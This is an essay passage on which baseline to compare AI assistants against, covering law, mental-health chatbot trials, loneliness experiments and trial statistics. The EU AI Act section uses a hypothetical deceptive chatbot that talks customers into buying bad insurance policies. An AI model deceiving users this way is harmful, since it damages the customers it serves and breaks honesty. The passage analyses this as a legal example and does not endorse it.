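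These ideas aren't new for OpenAI. Its *Model Spec* (2025) said that models should express uncertainty to limit the harm from their errors, and an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is whether to answer a medical question from someone who can't reach a doctor.

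Models don't always follow these documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4.1 scored lower on the rules about regulated advice, such as medical or legal, while OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals. Both companies have since released much stronger models and rewritten their documents, so these scores may be a poor guide to current assistants.

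### What the law compares AI with

The ban on manipulative and deceptive AI in Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, changes what they would otherwise have decided, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, even if they didn't intend the effect. Tappin points out that what people would "otherwise" have decided could mean what they would have decided without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of information.

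The choice of standard could decide whether a chatbot is judged harmful. Suppose a deceptive chatbot persuades 60 of every 100 customers to buy a bad insurance policy. Without any adviser, 20 would have bought it; with an honest version of the chatbot, 25; and with a salesman, 70. The chatbot causes 40 extra bad purchases by the first comparison and 35 by the second, but prevents 10 by the third. In research on political persuasion, the measured effect of chatbots also depends on the comparison. Tappin reports that recent chatbots have a consistently large effect compared with no message and a smaller one compared with written text. The evidence is mixed on whether they have any advantage over video advertisements.

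The second comparison seems to fit the Act best, because the Act bans the use of certain techniques. A court would then consider what the customer would have decided if the chatbot hadn't used them. Under the third comparison, a company could legally deceive its customers wherever salesmen were worse. By mid-2026, regulators had not brought a major case that would test this.

American negligence law has two standards that could apply to AI developers. Under the ordinary standard, a jury decides whether the company acted as a reasonable person would have. Under the professional standard, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers, the company is judged by the customs of its profession. The legal scholar Bryan Choi examined this choice in *AI Malpractice* (2024), which Rebecca Crootof reviewed for the legal scholarship site Jotwell.

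Choi would apply the professional standard when the work depends on uncertain judgement, some serious harm is unavoidable, and society can't do without the service. He thought AI development met the first two conditions but not yet the third. For now he preferred strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Crootof notes that the professional standard could protect a company like OpenAI, which could argue that it takes more precautions than most of its competitors. The standard would be easy to meet in an industry where careless practice is customary.

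Neither standard demands an ideal answer, since a careful doctor can still be wrong. They also don't usually let a doctor defend careless treatment by pointing to a worse healer nearby. But a plaintiff has to show that the carelessness made a difference. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman drank tea that contained arsenic, and the hospital doctor on duty refused to see him. The court found the doctor negligent but rejected the claim, because proper treatment would have come too late to save the man. It compared what happened with what a careful doctor would have achieved.

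Some American states have set stricter limits on AI in mental health care. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and therapists can't leave therapeutic decisions or conversations to AI. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. California more broadly prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they aren't human and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

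Illinois in effect compares every chatbot with a licensed therapist, even if the resident who wants help faces months on a waiting list. The law may protect people from dangerous advice in a crisis, and from believing that they are getting treatment when they aren't. But it may also move some people from a product that experts adapted for therapy to a general-purpose chatbot, which they can still tell about their problems. The rules in Nevada and California mainly address what users think they are getting, and such rules are easier to justify without knowing what help users would otherwise get.

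The alternatives to a chatbot can be better or worse for a lonely person. In an experiment Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 or an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in people who talked to GPT-3 or a stranger, and didn't fall in the others. A ban on companion chatbots might therefore do no harm if people talked to one another instead, but some harm if they watched videos.

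### Matching the standard to the decision

The right baseline depends on what the person making the decision could do instead.

| Decision | Compare the assistant with |
|---|---|
| How to improve it | A correct and complete answer |
| Whether to release it | What each group of users would rely on without it |
| Whether to restrict it | What users would turn to under the restriction |
| Whether to fund it | The best other use of the money |
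| Whether to use it tonight | The best source the user can reach tonight |

A developer improving an assistant can change its answers, so she needs to know how they differ from correct ones. The realistic alternative still helps her set priorities, because an error matters more if users would have got the answer right without the assistant than if they would have made the same mistake.

A developer deciding whether to release an assistant should look beyond its average effect, which can hide a loss for users who would otherwise have reached an expert. She should try to direct those users to the expert before accepting that loss. She could also delay the release to improve the assistant. If it adds 15 right choices per 100 farmers now and would add 20 after three more months of work, releasing it now and updating it later is better than waiting, provided the early mistakes don't do lasting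 damage. A farmer can recover from a bad season more easily than a child can from an overdose, so she should wait longer to release advice about medicine doses than advice about crops. She should fix any deception by the assistant, whatever advice users would otherwise get.

Before banning medical advice from chatbots, a regulator should predict how many people would instead see a doctor, search the web or switch to a foreign chatbot that still gives it despite the ban. A narrower rule, such as requiring chatbots to tell people with chest pain to seek emergency care, may prevent much of the harm without taking away the rest of the advice.

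A funder has to compare the assistant not only with the users' current sources of advice but also with whatever else the money could buy, such as text messages, another extension agent or seed vouchers.

Mollick's "best available human" is a good standard for someone who needs help tonight, because she can change her own habits. A mother with a feverish child probably doesn't know how accurate any of her sources are, but she can quickly find out whether a pharmacist will answer the phone.

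## How should an evaluation choose and report its comparison?

Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to release an AI assistant that advises people who fall ill. Its evaluators could work in six steps:

1. Name the decision, since it determines the baseline. For a release, that is whatever each group of users would rely on without the assistant.
2. Identify the likely users, including their illnesses, their languages and the help they can reach.
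3. Measure their mix of alternatives, using surveys, browsing records or experiments that take assistants away.
4. Test the assistant and the alternatives on the same cases, and score them all by the same rules.
5. Measure what people do after getting the advice.
6. Report the average result, the result for each group of users and any serious harms, alongside the distance from the ideal answer.

The evaluators should commit to a baseline in writing before they see any results, or they will be tempted to choose one that suits the ministry.

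### A worked example

In this invented example, the ministry expects 1,000 users. Its survey suggests that 40% of them would otherwise ask a neighbour, 25% would go to a clinic, 20% would search the web and 15% would ask nobody. The evaluators then give people the same cases and count how many choose the right course of action with each source. The share who would choose correctly without the assistant is

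0.40 × 30% + 0.25 × 55% + 0.20 × 45% + 0.15 × 20% = 37.75%.

The assistant is right in 80% of cases when the evaluators test it alone, but only 50% of people choose correctly after using it. The table also counts serious harms, such as a dangerous dose or a missed emergency.

| Usual source | Users | Right without the assistant | Right with it | Serious harms without it | Serious harms with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
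| Neighbour | 400 | 120 (30%) | 200 (50%) | 12 (3%) | 8 (2%) |
| Clinic | 250 | 137.5 (55%) | 125 (50%) | 2.5 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Web search | 200 | 90 (45%) | 100 (50%) | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| Nobody | 150 | 30 (20%) | 75 (50%) | 6 (4%) | 3 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 377.5 (37.75%) | 500 (50%) | 24.5 (2.45%) | 20 (2%) |

The assistant scores 50 points below the ideal answer but 12.25 points above the mix of alternatives. Serious harms fall from 24.5 to 20 per 1,000 users overall. However, people who would otherwise have gone to a clinic are 5 points worse off with the assistant, and serious harms among them double.

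An evaluator who skipped the fifth step and compared the assistant's 80% with the mix's 37.75% would report a gain of 42.25 points, more than three times the real gain. The developer can still use the 80% to see where the 50-point shortfall comes from. Roughly 20 points come from wrong answers, and the other 30 are lost between the assistant's answer and the user's decision, so a more accurate model would fix less than half of the shortfall.

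If the assistant sent the 250 clinic users to a clinic and they all went, 512.5 users would choose correctly and serious harms would fall to 17.5. In practice some would stay at home, so the evaluators should test how many follow the advice.

If the ministry publishes every row, other countries can put in their own shares. If the accuracy and harm rates stay the same, the assistant increases the number of right choices as long as fewer than 78% of users would otherwise have gone to a clinic, but it also increases the number of serious harms once that share passes 48%. In a country where the share is 60%, the assistant would lead to more right choices and more serious harms, and a reader who was shown only the accuracy results would recommend it.

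The example assumes that every group does equally well with the assistant. Real groups may not, so the evaluators should measure each one separately.

### The same answer for different users

An answer can also be safe for one user and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat somewhat less is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but may harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

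To see how much this matters, the researchers asked people with experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be ill, isolated and in debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered common questions about health and money that contained no personal details. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without access to the client's profile.

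When o3 was given the profiles of highly vulnerable clients, its average rating dropped from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with low vulnerability, the rating stayed about the same or rose.

When the researchers added up to five facts about the client to each question, the ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose only to almost 4, so having users say more about themselves may not be enough. Users don't seem to misjudge which facts matter, because the five they said they were most likely to mention were nearly the same as the five professionals considered most relevant.

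Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, and a rater that has just read about someone's illness and debts may look harder for dangers, so I trust the direction of the change more than its size. The ratings also don't show whether these clients would have found safer advice elsewhere. Someone who writes a web page about getting in shape doesn't know which readers have had anorexia either. So evaluators who show a rater the user's profile when scoring the assistant should also show it when scoring the alternatives.

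### What a waiting list does to a result

In the Therabot trial, the researchers gave 106 people unlimited access to the therapy chatbot and put 104 others on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among Therabot's users. Symptoms of anxiety fell by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%.

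Those percentages measure how much Therabot's users improved from the start of the trial, so they overstate the chatbot's effect if people on the waiting list also improved.

Even the difference between the treated and control groups depends on what the control group receives. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 trials with more than 41,000 participants. Therapy appeared to reduce depression by 0.95 standard deviations when the control group was on a waiting list, but by 0.63 when it received usual care. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations during a trial, and those in usual care by 0.64. This 0.27 difference accounts for most of the 0.32 gap between the two estimates.

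So patients on a waiting list still improve on average, but less than patients in usual care. One proposed reason is that people put off trying to change until the promised treatment starts. We can't simply take a third off Therabot's result, though, because all 333 trials tested treatments with some human support.

Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". He was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have differed in how ill they were or how they came to be treated. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that Therabot's participants had responded to advertisements on Meta's platforms. To support Jacobson's comparison, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some participants to a human therapist.

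A waiting list has some justification as a baseline here, because almost 75% of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy, and Jacobson says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But people on the list were promised a chatbot the next month, which gave them a reason to wait that most untreated people don't have. A usual-source control group would have included people with no treatment without giving them that reason. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stood ready to intervene, so a chatbot released without such supervision might do worse.

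Pooled results from chatbot trials don't all follow the pattern in Cuijpers and colleagues' data. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) reports that chatbots reduced students' depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no treatment. It found no reliable gain over another conversational program, but that result is based on only two comparisons. In *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026), the effect was slightly larger against active control groups (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49), but the difference could be due to chance.

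Such reviews compare separate trials, which also differ in their chatbots and patients. An "active" control can be anything from a booklet to a therapist, so more specific categories help. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) sorted control groups into human care, self-help reading and no treatment in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*. But they found only 15 usable studies, and their estimate for chatbots based on language models ranged from a large harm to a very large benefit.

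### A chatbot, a stranger, a video or a journal

A single experiment can include several baselines. In the loneliness experiment that Tappin discusses, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of spending 15 minutes (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The last column gives the fall in loneliness in standard deviations.

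| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points in the chatbot group. That is 11.7 points better than doing nothing, 3.7 points better than YouTube and 0.4 points worse than talking to a stranger. Only the difference from doing nothing is clear. The fall in the chatbot group was statistically significant and the fall in the YouTube group wasn't, but the published figures imply that the 3.7-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

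A fifth group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person. The researchers analysed only the 37% who believed it, whose loneliness fell by 9.9 points. They also excluded about half of all participants for failing a comprehension check, although including them gave similar results. They moved anyone who was due to meet a stranger but couldn't be matched within a minute to the posing chatbot. These exclusions and transfers make it less certain that random assignment produced groups that were alike at the start, and their starting scores did differ by up to 11 points.

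In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each conversation reduced loneliness from 36.6 points to 30.7 on average, about 5.5 points below the control group. The control group therefore averaged about 36, close to the chatbot users' level before each conversation, so the relief seems to have largely worn off by the next day. The published version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls the reductions "momentary".

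The chatbot's instructions also affected how much it helped. De Freitas and colleagues tested the same GPT-4 model with two sets of instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points as a caring companion and by 2.1 as a formal assistant. A result for one product may therefore be weak evidence about another built on the same model.

Two studies that used journaling as a baseline seem to have conflicting results. According to Tappin, an experiment in the published paper found that talking to GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than journaling did. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students in which a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely.

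Both results may be right. De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured how people felt right after a conversation, while the Canadian researchers looked for a change over two weeks. Also, a fellow student, unlike an anonymous stranger online, is someone you might meet on campus. Tappin points out that the first set of experiments left out time with friends or family, which may be the baseline that matters most to people worried about chatbots.

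### Better, or not much worse?

De Freitas and colleagues describe the chatbot as "on par" with a stranger because both reduced loneliness by a similar amount. But given the margin of error in the published figures, the chatbot could have relieved anywhere from about 7 points less loneliness than the stranger to about 6 points more. A 7-point deficit would be as large as the chatbot's whole effect. Researchers need one kind of test to show that two options differ and another to show that they are about equally good.

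In a superiority test, the assistant has to be better than the alternative. Researchers calculate a 95% interval for the difference, and the assistant passes if the whole interval is above zero. In a non-inferiority test, the assistant only has to be not much worse. Researchers decide beforehand on a margin *M*, the largest loss they would accept, and the assistant passes if the whole interval is above −*M*.

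Suppose the ministry runs a trial with 2,000 people. It asks everyone beforehand where they would normally go for advice, then gives a randomly chosen half the assistant and tells the rest to use their usual source. If the results match the worked example exactly, and the ministry accepts a margin of 10 percentage points, it gets these verdicts:

| Usual source | People in each half | Difference in right choices | 95% interval | Verdict |
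|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 400 | +20 | 13 to 27 | Superior |
| Clinic | 250 | −5 | −14 to 4 | Inconclusive |
| Web search | 200 | +5 | −5 to 15 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior |
| Nobody | 150 | +30 | 20 to 40 | Superior |
| Everyone | 1,000 | +12.25 | 8 to 17 | Superior |

In the clinic row, the assistant fails the non-inferiority test, and the interval includes a loss of 14 points. The ministry could easily misread this row and say in a press release that the assistant performed as well as a clinic, because the difference isn't statistically significant.

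Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test properly in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, a trial that referred adults at high risk of diabetes to either a fully automated AI programme or one led by human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met targets for weight, exercise or blood sugar, according to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. The lower limit for the difference was −8.2 points, and the AI programme passed. It would also have passed with a margin of 10 points, but not 5. Johns Hopkins Medicine reported the result under the headline *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). That claim had better support than Dartmouth's comparison of Therabot to a therapist, because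 this trial included the human coaches.

An evaluation should justify its choice of margin. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* explains how clinicians chose a margin for a new version of an established therapy for depression around childbirth. In the original trial of that therapy, 77% of treated women recovered, compared with 47% of untreated women. The clinicians set the margin at 10 points, so the new version could pass even if it lost up to a third of the original's 30-point benefit.

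That loss may be acceptable for a treatment that reaches many more women, but such losses can add up. If three new versions in a row are each 10 points worse than the one before, recovery falls from 77% to 47%, the same as with no treatment. Researchers should therefore compare each new version with the original therapy, or at least with an alternative recently shown to work.

Non-inferiority also means little if the alternative is useless. If a village healer only guesses, an assistant that does no worse than the healer may be no better than guessing. Non-inferiority is a sensible test for the ministry's clinic users because the clinic does some good and the assistant is cheaper and easier to reach. The ministry should require superiority for people who would otherwise ask nobody.

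### Why extra comparison groups need more people

Researchers could avoid arguing over a single baseline by including several. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups over three weeks, in which 44 people used an AI therapy app, 60 used ordinary ChatGPT and 43 got neither. On one of two depression scales, the app's users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than the people who got neither, and the ChatGPT users improved by 0.44 more. The difference between the app and ChatGPT was only 0.03.

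Compared only with the untreated group, the app would have looked promising. The comparison with the ChatGPT group suggests it may add little for someone who already has a chatbot on their phone. But with groups this small, the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 0.4 either way, so the app could still be noticeably better or worse than ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues call their trial a pilot and say they didn't design it to detect small effects.

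Adding groups raises the number of people a trial needs. Each new group has to be large enough by itself, and the stronger baselines tend to be closer to the assistant. As in the HIV trials, smaller differences take more people to detect. In the worked example, a trial would need about 36 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the assistant's 30-point lead over asking nobody, but about 1,560 per group for the same chance of detecting the 5-point difference from a clinic.

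The third reason is that more tests give chance more opportunities. If a trial makes four independent comparisons and none of the differences is real, the probability that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the four has to meet a 1.25% threshold. This raises the number needed for the clinic comparison from about 1,560 to about 2,200 per group. Kuta and colleagues used a slightly less strict version of this correction for their eight planned tests.

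The ministry can avoid much of this cost by using one large control group whose members consult their usual sources, instead of assigning people at random to neighbours, clinics and search engines, some of which they would never use. This design gives the average effect directly, as it did in the British trial of medical chatbots, and 250 people per group would be enough to detect the 12.25-point gain. If the ministry also records everyone's usual source beforehand, it can estimate the effect for each kind of user. For clinic users, it would still need about 1,560 people per group. Since clinic users make up a quarter of all users, recruiting extra clinic users would be cheaper than enlarging the whole trial.

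Detecting a change in serious harms takes far more people because such harms are rare. The ministry would need about 17,000 people per group to detect a fall from 2.45% to 2%, and about 2,300 clinic users per group to detect the doubling among them from 1% to 2%. Few trials of advice are that large, but a national release is. The ministry could introduce the assistant district by district, in an order chosen by lottery, and compare hospital admissions and deaths between districts that have it and districts that don't yet. This would take more people than a trial that assigned individuals, because people in the same district share clinics and outbreaks, but the ministry would be releasing the assistant to them anyway.
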